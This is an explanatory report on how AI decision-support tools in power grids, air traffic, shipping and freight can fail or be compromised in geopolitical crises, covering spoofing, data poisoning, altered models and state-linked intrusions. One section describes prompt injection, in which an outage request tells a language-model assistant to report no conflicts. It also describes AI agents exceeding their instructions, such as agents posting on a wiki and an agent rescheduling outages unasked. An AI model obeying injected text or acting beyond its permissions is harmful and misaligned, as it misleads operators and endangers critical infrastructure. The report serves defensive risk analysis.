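# Compromise of AI decision-support tools in power, transport and logistics during geopolitical crises: dependencies, monitoring and stress testing

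## AI decision tools in power, transport and logistics operations

Organisations that run power grids, air traffic, railways, ports and freight networks use software to forecast demand, rank problems and recommend actions. Some of this software uses machine learning, which means it learns patterns from past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Operators have recently begun to try large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, for reading documents and answering questions. People still make most decisions, but the advice they rely on may be wrong, missing or out of date in a geopolitical crisis such as a war, a blockade or a campaign of cyberattacks.

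A decision-support tool is software that forecasts, ranks or recommends while a person decides, whereas automatic control operates equipment without waiting for anyone. The grid of western North America uses both. If the main power lines between California and Oregon open, an automatic signal to Four Corners, in the Southwest, starts a deliberate split of the grid, and nobody approves the split at the time. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, states in its *RC West Summer 2026 Readiness Meeting* (2026) that staff must disable this automatic scheme in time when one plausible fault would be enough to trigger the split. Staff learn that they are one fault away from decision-support software that simulates faults.

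### Operational technology and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue model, which groups devices into levels by their distance from the physical process. In 2025 guidance, the US and Australian cyber agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used the model to show the levels at which AI tends to be used.

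| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
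| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflow, analysis of data exported from OT |

Predictive machine-learning models mostly work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, because their outputs differ. A predictive model turns measurements into a number or category that an engineer can later compare with what happened. Language models generate text from text, usually with some randomness, so they can answer the same question differently on different days. The agencies strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions in OT.

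The Purdue model maps networks, but people can pass on and act on a tool's advice without a network connection. The level at which a decision-support tool runs is therefore a poor guide to how much damage its bad advice can do. For example, a language model on the business network may have no connection to any circuit breaker, but a breaker will still be opened if a planner reads the model's summary and approves an outage.

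### A day in a power control room

RC West, part of CAISO, monitors grid reliability for much of the western United States. It starts preparing for the next day at 09:00 by reviewing the weather, including an outlook for peak demand up to eight days ahead. At 19:00 staff review the next day's planning study with an operations engineer. A report with a colour-coded status goes out at midnight. If the colour is orange or red, regional conference calls follow at 03:00 or 04:00, and at 06:15 RC West speaks to the neighbouring coordinators.

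Grid operations start from forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. Demand minus wind and solar output is net load, the power that other plants, batteries and imports have to supply. ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas, aims to keep the average error in its day-ahead net-load forecast under 4,000 MW. Woodfin (2026), in *System Operations Update*, told ERCOT's board in February that the forecast had met the target, and ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) repeated this in May. The target allows a wide margin, equal to about 6 percent of the record November demand that ERCOT saw in 2025, or roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. An error planted in a forecast could therefore be large in absolute terms and still look like ordinary forecast error.

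Since June 2025, ERCOT's operators have also had forecasts of how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power its cryptocurrency miners will draw. The battery forecast uses machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes the mining forecast as machine learning too, but Woodfin later described it as using a statistical model. Both forecasts update every hour and look ahead two hours, a day and a week. ERCOT averages seven models for the main result and runs a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

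Averaging works well when models err in different directions, but the seven battery models all take the wind, solar and demand forecasts as inputs, so a bad wind forecast would push them the same way. This is a small case of common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that were meant to back each other up.

Contingency screening software tests how the grid would respond to a contingency, which is the loss of a component such as a line or a generator. It first estimates the condition of the whole grid from many imperfect measurements, a step called state estimation. It then simulates each loss in turn and flags those that would overload other components or push voltages out of bounds. CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee Public Session* (2026) reports that RC West solves more than 10,000 contingencies in every real-time run. In December 2025, an average of about 2.5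 of them failed to reach a solution.

This is conventional, physics-based calculation with no language model in it. It still has weaknesses. For example, CAISO's procedures let operators filter out nuisance voltage warnings caused by known problems with the state estimate. If the real-time tools indicate that the grid may be in an insecure state, staff have 15 minutes to show that the result is false. If they can't, they begin precautions such as pausing scheduled outages, and at 30 minutes they declare the insecure state. Accepting the warning unless somebody disproves it is the right default for safety, but it can leave the person responsible for the decision with only 15 minutes to find a mistake.

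Grid operators also have to sort urgent alarms from trivial ones as they arrive from substations and power plants. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has built an assistant called aLLarMa to help. An operator types a question in plain English and receives a table, a diagram and an explanation. EPRI (2026) presented it at a webinar in March as a free test site. The online version was at an early stage, covered one substation and had recently begun suggesting basic actions. EPRI claimed that the design eliminates hallucinations (plausible answers that the model has made up) but gave no test results, so the claim deserves caution until someone outside EPRI has tested it. At the same webinar, EPRI introduced Watt the Forecast, which displays weather for grid operators, and Raphson, which sets up and runs engineering studies once an engineer has approved the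 scope.

eGridGPT tackles the alarm problem from inside the utility's own walls. It comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, and its alarm dashboard runs a model on local machines with money from the Department of Energy. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented the dashboard in June and was frank about the obstacles. Confidentiality agreements keep grid data away from model developers, extreme cases are missing from the training data, and utilities under North American security standards will not accept the cloud. Choi named no utility that uses the dashboard in live operations.

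Language models have gone furthest in reviewing outage requests. Owners of power plants and lines ask permission to take equipment out of service, and each request may conflict with others. RC West receives more than 700 new requests a day and has about 3,000 outages active at any time. Until recently, CAISO staff reviewed requests by hand, as Latitude Media described in July 2025. They read each request, looked up past cases and procedures, and ran calculations to see the effect on the grid.

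Genie, a product of the software supplier Open Access Technology International (OATI), takes over part of that reading. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe CAISO's plan for it in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Separate software agents look for anomalies in new requests, identify the lines and areas affected, and suggest next steps. When an operator asks a question, the system retrieves relevant procedures and past requests, and the language model uses and cites them in its answer. Operators make the final decisions. OATI hosts Genie in its own data centres, where CAISO's outage data is already stored. This keeps the data off other networks, but it also means that OATI hosts both the assistant and the records it uses.

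Accounts of Genie's progress differ. In July 2025 CAISO staff were testing four agents one at a time, with integration planned for December. A year later Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, wrote that Genie was live in production and checked more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, was reporting what a CAISO engineer had told a conference panel. In its own slides from May 2026, CAISO mentioned only that RC West was "testing a new AI tool" to monitor next-day capacity. This may well be the capacity display that Khuhro described as live two months later. Both accounts can be true if the tool moved from test to production over the summer. Khuhro's figures cover only time saved, not the number of conflicts Genie missed, which matters more for grid reliability.

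### Air traffic, rail, ports and freight

The clearest example in air traffic is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories tool, or SMART. It uses 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity and which flights could take another route. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace. Local managers at those facilities decide whether to act.

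The FAA began limited operations of SMART with three Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026. On 10 November it announced that the tool would cover the airspace of all 22 US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. As evidence, it cited 180 rerouted flights that saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. More than two dozen members of Congress had asked for a pause, and for details of how the agency had tested the tool for safety and trained its staff. As Pope noted, the November announcement did not answer those questions. The FAA can learn something about routine congestion from 180 flights over seven weeks around one city, but very little about how the tool would perform on a day when several of the data streams are wrong at once.

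Three people stand between SMART's output and an aircraft. How much protection they provide depends on what each of them can see. A local manager who receives a recommendation without the data behind it can judge whether it suits local conditions, but cannot tell if the weather feed in Washington is faulty.

The same arrangement suits rail, ports and freight. A rail dispatcher who must hold one of two trains at a passing loop wants a predicted arrival time for each. A port planner assigns berths and cranes using ships' predicted arrival times, and a freight desk chooses from a ranked list of routes and carriers. They usually have more time to decide than a grid operator, but they rely heavily on other organisations' data, such as ship positions, customs clearances, road conditions and other carriers' timetables. Closing a strait or border can also disrupt their tools, because a route that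 was the cheapest on every day in the historical record may become unavailable overnight.

### In use, on trial and on paper

| Tool | Job | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT battery and crypto-mining forecasts | Show operators whether energy will be sufficient | In use since June 2025, with tuning still under way in February 2026 |
| FAA SMART | Recommend reroutes before congestion builds | In use since September 2026, national expansion announced in November |
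| OATI Genie at CAISO | Check and summarise outage requests | Pilot in 2025; in production by July 2026 according to Khuhro |
| EPRI aLLarMa | Sort and explain alarms | Early-stage public test version, March 2026 |
| EPRI Watt the Forecast | Display weather for grid operators | Presented in March 2026, no live use reported |
| eGridGPT alarm dashboard | Explain alarms on local machines | Government-funded research, June 2026 |
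| ERCOT price-anomaly detector | Find bad data behind odd market prices | In development, August 2025 |
| ERCOT language-model support for operators | Suggest actions in emergencies | Proposal, August 2025 |

The most ambitious uses are at the bottom of the table. ERCOT's white paper describes two, both of which were only ideas when it was written. In the first, language models would read live grid data and recommend emergency steps, including load shedding (cutting off some customers to save the rest of the system). In the second, machine learning would speed up power-flow studies, which are so slow that ERCOT has to limit how many it runs in real time.

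However, money and staff are moving in that direction. ERCOT (2025) announced a new data and AI organisation that would start work in January 2026, and *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. This table will soon be out of date, and its upper rows are likely to grow.

### Three kinds of failure

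An invented company, Regional Power, will help to distinguish the failures. It serves a territory whose demand peaks at 10,000 MW. A cloud provider hosts its demand forecast, which planners use each morning to decide which power plants should run the next day. On ordinary days the forecast misses by about 200 MW. The company also has a language-model assistant that summarises outage requests for the coordinator who approves them. Neither tool is unusual. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a partnership on AI-driven forecasting between Google and Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, and the assistant is a simpler version of a tool like Genie.

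*Corrupted advice* means that the tool is running and its output looks normal, but something has altered the data, model or text behind it. If Regional Power's temperature feed read five degrees too warm on a winter evening, the forecast would come out 700 MW low and the planners would schedule too few plants. An attacker or a broken sensor could cause this. Accidental corruption is common, and it suggests how long deliberate corruption might last. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong input data in the software that dispatches power plants, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

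*Lost service* means no advice arrives. The provider's data centre may have failed, a government may have ordered the provider to stop serving Regional Power, or the company may have cut the connection itself to keep an intruder out. Staff usually notice a loss quickly, unless the screen still shows that morning's forecast as if it were current.

In *conditions outside the training data*, an AI tool can give wrong advice even when every input is accurate and nobody has tampered with the software. For example, if the government asks households to turn down their heating and two steelworks shut for lack of ore, demand might fall 900 MW below any January level in the training data. The resulting loss of accuracy is usually called drift. It can develop over years, as customers buy heat pumps, or within an afternoon.

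Here, compromise means any hostile act that makes a tool's advice wrong, unavailable or untrustworthy. Drift alone does not count because no one has attacked the tool, although an adversary can cause drift by, for example, cutting a gas pipeline.

Operators need to distinguish drift, corruption and loss of service because the remedy for one may not help with another, or may make it worse. Retraining a model on the latest data is a sensible response to drift, but if that data is corrupted, retraining makes the error permanent. A second cloud provider protects against loss of service, but not against a fault in a weather feed that both providers use. Corruption and drift also look the same to a planner at first. In either case, for example, a forecast that was accurate last week may now be wrong by 700 MW.

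These failures are more likely to occur together in a crisis, because a crisis raises the risk of each one. Hostile states have more reason to tamper. Governments impose sanctions and export controls, suppliers withdraw, and cables and data centres become targets. People also change how they heat their homes, travel and trade. One failure can lead to another or hide it. When Regional Power disconnects its networks to stop an attack, it loses its cloud forecast. When drift has already made the forecast erratic, a planted error of 300 MW no longer stands out.

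Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each of the three failures strikes Regional Power in one week out of 100. If they were independent, all three would occur in the same week about once in a million weeks. Now suppose the overall rate of each failure is the same, but one week in 50 is a crisis week, in which each failure has a one-in-five chance. The probability of all three together is then roughly 1/50 × (1/5)³, or about one week in 6,200. That is 160 times as likely, even if the failures are independent of one another within a crisis week.

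This argument is based on how failures arise, not on a count of incidents, and crises also have some effects that lower the risk of failure, such as extra staff on shift and closer attention to odd readings. In the made-up numbers, 60 percent of the failures of each kind still happen in ordinary weeks, almost always one at a time. Regional Power's incident log would therefore consist mostly of isolated faults that staff had handled well, and a manager who planned from it would conclude that the forecast, the assistant and the people checking them seldom fail together.

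## How a decision tool comes to give wrong advice

Regional Power's demand forecast starts with thermometers. Their readings go to a weather service and then to the cloud provider, which stores them in an archive. The provider trains the forecasting model on that archive and runs the model each morning on the latest data. The planner sees the result as a curve on a screen, and anyone who can alter one of these steps can alter that curve.

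The company's language-model assistant has a shorter chain of dependencies, but it takes in text that outsiders wrote. An AI agent, software that works through a task in several steps and can operate other programs, may also do more than anyone asked.

| What goes wrong | What the operator sees | Access an attacker needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or missing measurements | Impossible values, gaps, or a plausible figure that is wrong | Control of a sensor or feed; for satellite navigation, only a transmitter within range | Other sensors, physical laws |
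| Poisoned training data | A model that passes its usual tests but errs in some conditions | Write access to the archive, or a false feed that runs long enough to fill it | The volume of good data, clean copies |
| Altered model or update | A crash, or normal service from a changed file | Rights to publish or install software | Signature checks, a saved earlier version |
| Hostile text | A fluent summary with something left out or added | The ability to submit a document that the model will process | Reading the original, giving the model no power to act |
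| Stolen supplier account | A routine login by a known supplier | A valid password or open session | A second login factor, narrow permissions |
| Agent exceeding its instructions | A finished task, plus changes nobody requested | None, because the agent uses permissions it already has | Read-only access, human approval |

### False positions at sea and in the air

Satellite navigation is the best-documented case of corrupted inputs. Ships calculate their position using satellite systems such as the US Global Positioning System (GPS) and broadcast it, along with their speed and course, over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Ports, insurers and freight companies use these broadcasts to predict arrivals. Jamming drowns the satellite signal in noise, so the receiver loses its position, while spoofing imitates the signal and makes the receiver calculate a false position. News reports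 and company counts often use "jamming" for both.

In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, the navigation researcher Todd Humphreys explains that a spoofer imitates all the satellites from a single antenna. An experienced crew soon notices when the chart shows the ship circling on land, and can steer by radar, binoculars and the shoreline instead. But the ship's AIS transmitter takes its position from the same satellite receiver as the chart, so it broadcasts the false position to everyone else, including port planners a hundred miles away who can't check it by sight.

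Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* counts about 978,000 jamming events in the first quarter of 2026, 98 percent of them in the Gulf. The sharpest rise followed the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran on 28 February. Interference had affected about 6,700 vessels worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, and Windward counted an average of 972 affected ships a day in mid-June 2025. The company sells ship-tracking software, which gives it good data but also a reason to stress the problem. Some of its figures count events and others count ships, and one ship can produce many events, so these figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. DefenseMirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz* gives a like-for-like comparison from Windward, which found interference on more than 1,650 vessels across West Asia on 7 March 2026, 55 percent more than a week earlier.

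Much of this false data is easy to reject. Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) describes about 120 ships that appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi in May, reporting nearly 50 knots while staying in the same place. A tanker near Jebel Ali reported 102.2 knots, though tankers of its type usually travel at about 16. A filter that allowed no ships on land and no tankers above 30 knots would reject both. However, Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reported a pattern in March that such a filter could miss. Ships off the coast of the United Arab Emirates seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, on tracks they were not following.

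A slightly false position can mislead a planner more than an absurd one because nothing on the screen looks wrong. A tanker 160 nautical miles from port and travelling at 16 knots should arrive in ten hours. If a false position puts it 40 miles closer, the software predicts seven and a half. The planner then clears a berth two and a half hours early, perhaps by sending another ship back to anchor.

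Reports from the Gulf come close to this. At the start of the war, Windward found ships that appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian soil. It warned of false compliance alerts, which tell a bank or insurer that a ship may have broken sanctions. Such an alert is automated advice, and hostile interference can make it wrong. But Windward described false alerts only as a risk and gave no count of them, and whoever jammed GPS was presumably targeting drones and missiles rather than compliance software.

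Interference also happens far from the Gulf. *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), published by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, reports on a Georgia Tech study of ships around the world. It also mentions the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025 after suspected interference. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach in California made radio calls during GPS trouble. Haley and Goward (2026) treat the incident as a lesson for the whole industry in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*.

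Aircraft have the same weakness. Katola (2026) reported in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* that interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, Finland, in November 2026. The crew climbed away, changed runway and direction, and still landed on time. There was also interference over Stockholm that month. Experts disagreed about the source, with a Danish naval officer pointing mostly to Russia and an analyst suspecting a ship in the Baltic that had switched off its tracker. Operators have to decide whether to trust a data feed well before anyone has established who corrupted it.

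### False grid measurements

Grid measurements are harder to fake convincingly than ship positions, because they have to agree with one another. If 100 MW flows into a substation and two lines carry 60 MW and 40 MW out, falsifying the 60 MW reading to show 80 MW leaves a 20 MW mismatch. State estimation software checks for mismatches like this. A forger therefore has to change several readings consistently, which requires control of more than one sensor and a good knowledge of how the grid is connected.

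The laws of physics make grid data harder to forge, but not impossible. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes laboratory work in which researchers took methods that fool image-recognition software and used them against models that detect false grid data. The methods were much less effective there because the altered readings also had to obey the laws of physics. Other researchers have since designed attacks that obey those laws and still pass the standard test for bad data.

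It also protects only some of a decision-support tool's inputs. No law of physics links the temperature feed in Regional Power's demand forecast to the flow on a particular line. A reading five degrees too warm is plausible, and only a second thermometer or a suspicious planner would catch it.

### State-linked access to infrastructure networks

Forging consistent grid data requires knowledge of the grid and access to its systems, and state-backed groups have been acquiring both. The best-known is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has broken into infrastructure organisations on Guam and the US mainland since mid-2021. Microsoft concluded in 2023, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

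Volt Typhoon stayed in the operational technology (OT) network of Littleton Electric Light & Water Departments, a small Massachusetts utility, for nearly a year. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the group was after operating procedures and the layout of the grid. CSIS sees this as preparation for attacks on physical equipment. The same information would help an attacker forge measurements, although there is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon has tried.

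Volt Typhoon is still active. In October 2026 security researchers at Black Lotus Labs described "Silent Train", a chain of hijacked office routers and other devices through which the group reaches its targets. The group can rebuild a chain in under two minutes, so defenders have no fixed network to take down. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the researchers had notified hundreds of victims, including energy, rail, maritime and aviation organisations. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected. An intruder in a company's office network may still be far from reaching its OT, so the number of victims is a poor guide to how many control rooms are at risk.

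Iranian-linked hackers have altered the data that operators see on their screens. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and others, 2026), an advisory published in April and updated in July, describes attacks on the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Since at least March 2026, the hackers have disrupted these controllers at US government, water and energy organisations, reaching them over the internet, where their owners had left them exposed. They also disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. The agencies think the campaign escalated in response to the hostilities with Iran.

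The advisory does not involve AI, but it matters to anyone who uses an alarm assistant such as EPRI's aLLarMa. If an intruder has disabled the alarms at the controller, the assistant has none to sort, so it would summarise its inputs correctly and still report a quiet plant.

Poland suffered the opposite problem, a loss of data. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, an attacker hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national incident response team, the attacker wrecked the controllers that connect the farms' substations to the grid companies. The farms kept generating power, but the grid companies lost contact with them. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the attacker's data-wiping program.

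CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed in August that the attacker had reached a second plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, and had shut down a steam turbine and a water-treatment system there. The attacker got in through a private mobile-data network, where a configuration error let any device communicate with any other. CERT Polska found the same set-up at other Polish organisations. The plant's staff responded quickly and the heating stayed on.

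CERT Polska judged that Poland's grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The effect of such an attack on a decision-support tool depends on how the software handles missing data. Suppose Regional Power's wind farms report 600 MW at 09:00 and then stop sending data, and the software keeps showing 600 MW. If the wind has dropped by noon and the farms are producing 200 MW, the operators are counting on 400 MW that isn't there. A blank field would be better, because the operators would know the reading was missing.

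### Poisoned data and altered models

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. It takes longer than falsifying a live reading, because the attacker must either get into the archive or feed it false readings for long enough to affect the model, and then wait for the next training run.

A large amount of good data offers only some protection, because false readings can be concentrated in rare conditions. Suppose Regional Power trains its forecast on two years of history, or 730 days, of which only 12 were severely cold. Falsifying an ordinary week would corrupt about 1 percent of the archive and probably do little harm. Falsifying six of the cold days would corrupt even less of the archive, but half of its data on severe cold. The forecast would then be accurate for most of the year and wrong on the winter evenings when errors would do the most harm. If engineers test the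 model on days held back from the same archive, the test data may contain the same false readings, and the model would then pass.

CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that data poisoning can be inadvertent. Jamming in the Gulf, for example, has left ship-tracking records that show tankers travelling at 100 knots and ships parked at airports. If a company trains an arrival-time model on the region's 2026 data without removing these errors, the model's predictions could be wrong even after the jamming stops.

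Little research has examined deliberate poisoning in industrial settings. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a laboratory study of contaminated training data, notes that most earlier work dealt with evasion, in which the attacker disguises the live inputs without changing the model. In one earlier experiment, researchers could manipulate a detector while controlling only some of the variables it monitored. The study concludes from its review of this work that a high score on clean data is no evidence that a model can withstand an attack.

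An attacker could replace the model instead of corrupting the data. A trained model is a file of numbers, and an engineer can't tell by reading it whether somebody has changed a few of them. The usual protection is a digital signature, which shows that a file came from its maker and that nobody has altered it since. The Polish attack shows how this protection can fail with ordinary software. At most of the wind and solar farms, the attacker logged in with default passwords and loaded corrupted firmware (a device's built-in software) onto the controllers. Some of these controllers could check signatures, but none had the feature switched on. Even if it had been on, a flaw that the maker later fixed could have let the attacker bypass it. The corrupted file also carried a version number that none of the farms used.

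Those controllers crashed, so the damage was obvious. The Iranian advisory describes a better example of quiet tampering. At one US site, the hackers loaded a program that kept the controller's normal logic but added instructions overriding those that kept the equipment within safe limits. An altered forecasting model could likewise behave normally until a particular condition arose. The analogy may understate the difficulty for defenders, because engineers can't read a neural network line by line as they can a controller's program.

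### Hostile text, stolen accounts and overreaching agents

Language models receive their instructions and the documents they work on as one stream of text, and they don't reliably distinguish between the two. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions inside a document. At Regional Power, a contractor's outage request might include a line telling the assistant to report no conflicts. The coordinator would then see a summary with a conflict missing. The attacker would only need to submit a request or send a file that the assistant will process, without breaking into any system.

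Conventional software limits the harm. If taking a line out of service would overload its neighbours, contingency screening will show the overload regardless of the summary. But no simulation checks facts that exist only as prose, such as a note that a hospital's backup generator is under repair. If the summary leaves out that note, a coordinator could catch the omission by reading the original request, but the assistant is there so that coordinators don't have to read hundreds of requests a day.

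What the model can do also matters, because one that can approve requests can cause harm directly, while one that can only write summaries has to mislead a person first.

A stolen supplier account gives an intruder whatever rights the supplier has, which may include changing data, altering settings and installing a new model. The operator sees a familiar name logging in. Where one supplier hosts both an assistant and the records it draws on, as OATI does for CAISO, an intruder with enough access could in principle change both a record and the assistant's summary of it, so that comparing the two would not reveal the change.

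Attackers target suppliers and the software they use to manage customers' systems. Black Lotus Labs confirmed that Volt Typhoon had exploited previously unknown flaws in several such products. Matthews reports in *Cyber Attacks Bombard US Ports With 'Thousands' of Hacks* that in November 2026 the FBI linked an AI-powered hacking tool called ARTEX to a breach that affected customers of ConnectWise, a US software company. In Poland, the farms' remote-access accounts had no second login factor. CERT Polska noted that the industry commonly reuses the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could give access to many of them.

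Agents can cause trouble without an attacker. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been using the site as a message board. The incident did not involve infrastructure, but a similar one could. If Regional Power asked an agent to find conflicts between outage requests, for example, the agent might reschedule one of the requests to remove a conflict. This would be a compromise only if an injected instruction had caused it.

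An agent can act only within its permissions, which CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep narrow. The agencies recommend sending data out of OT to the AI system, with no standing connection back in. They also recommend logging each AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from a person's. Some companies, however, are giving agents more control. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), the security firm's chief executive, Robert Lee, describes early deployments in which agents make decisions at sites such as battery, solar and wind farms. Because these agents control equipment rather than just advise operators, a mistake would reach the equipment before a person had seen it.

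### No confirmed attack on a live AI decision tool

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known, confirmed case of an attacker corrupting an AI decision-support tool in live power, transport or logistics operations, though one may exist in a confidential or little-noticed report. The evidence is stronger for some routes into a tool than for others. False ship positions, altered control-room screens and corrupted firmware have all occurred in real incidents. Forged grid data has passed the standard checks in laboratory tests. The risks of prompt injection against an outage assistant and of an agent exceeding its authority in a control room are inferred from how language models work.

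Many reports that seem to describe a compromised decision tool are about attackers who used AI themselves. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which the attackers used or may have used AI. OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) records attacks that used AI-written scripts against energy, water and manufacturing systems. In ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026), Dragos describes an intruder in Mexico who used commercial AI models to find and target an OT network. AI may make such attacks faster and reduce the skill they require, but these attacks did not work by corrupting the victim's own AI tools.

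Criminals have deceived AI systems in other fields. MITRE, a US research organisation that collects such cases, cites one attack, on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, that caused losses of more than $77 million.

Infrastructure may have escaped attacks through its decision tools so far because attackers have simpler options. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who switched refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Someone who can do that has little need to alter a forecast and hope that a planner acts on it. Another possible reason is that many of the tools are very new. The FAA's SMART, for example, is less than three months old.

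Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. Lee warns that too many organisations fail to monitor their OT networks and so have little ability to find the cause when something goes wrong.

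## Dependence on government data and services

Regional Power buys its demand forecast from a company, but much of the data behind that forecast comes from governments. Public agencies launch weather balloons, run positioning satellites and measure rivers, and they give most of the results away. An operator may therefore have no contract or invoice for this data, which makes it easy to overlook that its tools depend on it.

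| Public service | Examples of providers | Tools that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather observations and forecasts | US National Weather Service, European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) | Demand, wind and solar forecasts; ship and flight routing |
| Satellite positions and time | US Space Force (GPS), European Union (Galileo) | Arrival predictions; grid measurements that need exact times |
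| Air traffic data | FAA, Eurocontrol | Congestion forecasts, airline recovery plans |
| River levels | US Geological Survey | Barge loading plans, hydropower forecasts |
| Customs status | US Customs and Border Protection | Delivery predictions, route rankings |
| Threat warnings | CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre | Software that ranks security flaws by urgency |

River and customs data matter most to freight. On the Mississippi, each foot of lost depth reduces a barge's load by roughly 200 tons, so a wrong gauge reading can leave a barge half empty or aground. Freight tools use customs messages to determine when a container may leave the port. If the messages stop, ships still arrive, but the tools can't predict when their cargo will move on.

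### Why AI weather models still need public observations

To make a weather forecast, agencies collect observations from balloons, satellites, aircraft, ships and ground stations. They combine these with a recent forecast to estimate the condition of the whole atmosphere at one moment, much as state estimation does for a power grid. A model then uses that estimate to predict how the atmosphere will change.

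AI has mostly replaced the last step of weather forecasting. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes two estimates of the atmosphere six hours apart and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Google DeepMind trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by ECMWF, an intergovernmental organisation. GraphCast therefore depended on public data for training and needs new public data for each forecast. If a company had its own copy but lost the data feed for three days, it would have to start from a three-day-old estimate, so its forecast for tomorrow would be about as good as a normal forecast for four days ahead.

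Some newer models, such as Aardvark Weather, a research system from 2025, forecast directly from observations. They do not need a supercomputer to estimate the starting conditions, but they still need the balloons and satellites that collect the observations.

The dependence also crosses borders. Many US utilities and energy traders use ECMWF forecasts alongside American ones, and the National Weather Service built its own AI model, launched in December 2025, from GraphCast. ECMWF in turn uses data from American satellites and balloons. The two sides divide up the polar orbits, with European satellites covering the mid-morning and American ones the afternoon. Smaller countries' weather services often start their local forecasts from the free US global model, so a US budget decision can affect foreign grid operators that have no dealings with the US government.

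### From a two-degree error to a shortage of reserves

On a cold evening, demand at Regional Power rises by about 150 MW for each degree Celsius that the temperature falls. If the weather feed is 2 degrees too warm, the demand forecast will be 2 × 150 = 300 MW too low. (The effect weakens over larger ranges, because heaters already at full power can't draw more. That is why the five-degree error described earlier came to 700 MW and not 750.)

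Suppose the planners forecast a peak of 9,000 MW for the next evening. They schedule 9,750 MW of capacity: 9,000 MW to meet the forecast, 500 MW in case the largest plant fails, and 250 MW for ordinary forecast error. Actual demand is 9,300 MW, which leaves 450 MW spare. The company can no longer cover the loss of its largest plant, although every customer still has power and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

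If the forecast also misses by its usual 200 MW in the same direction, demand will reach 9,500 MW. If the largest plant then fails, supply will fall to 9,250 MW, and Regional Power will have to import 250 MW or cut off some customers.

Imports may not be available, because the neighbours probably use the same public forecast. A neighbour twice the size, with demand twice as sensitive to temperature, would be 600 MW short itself.

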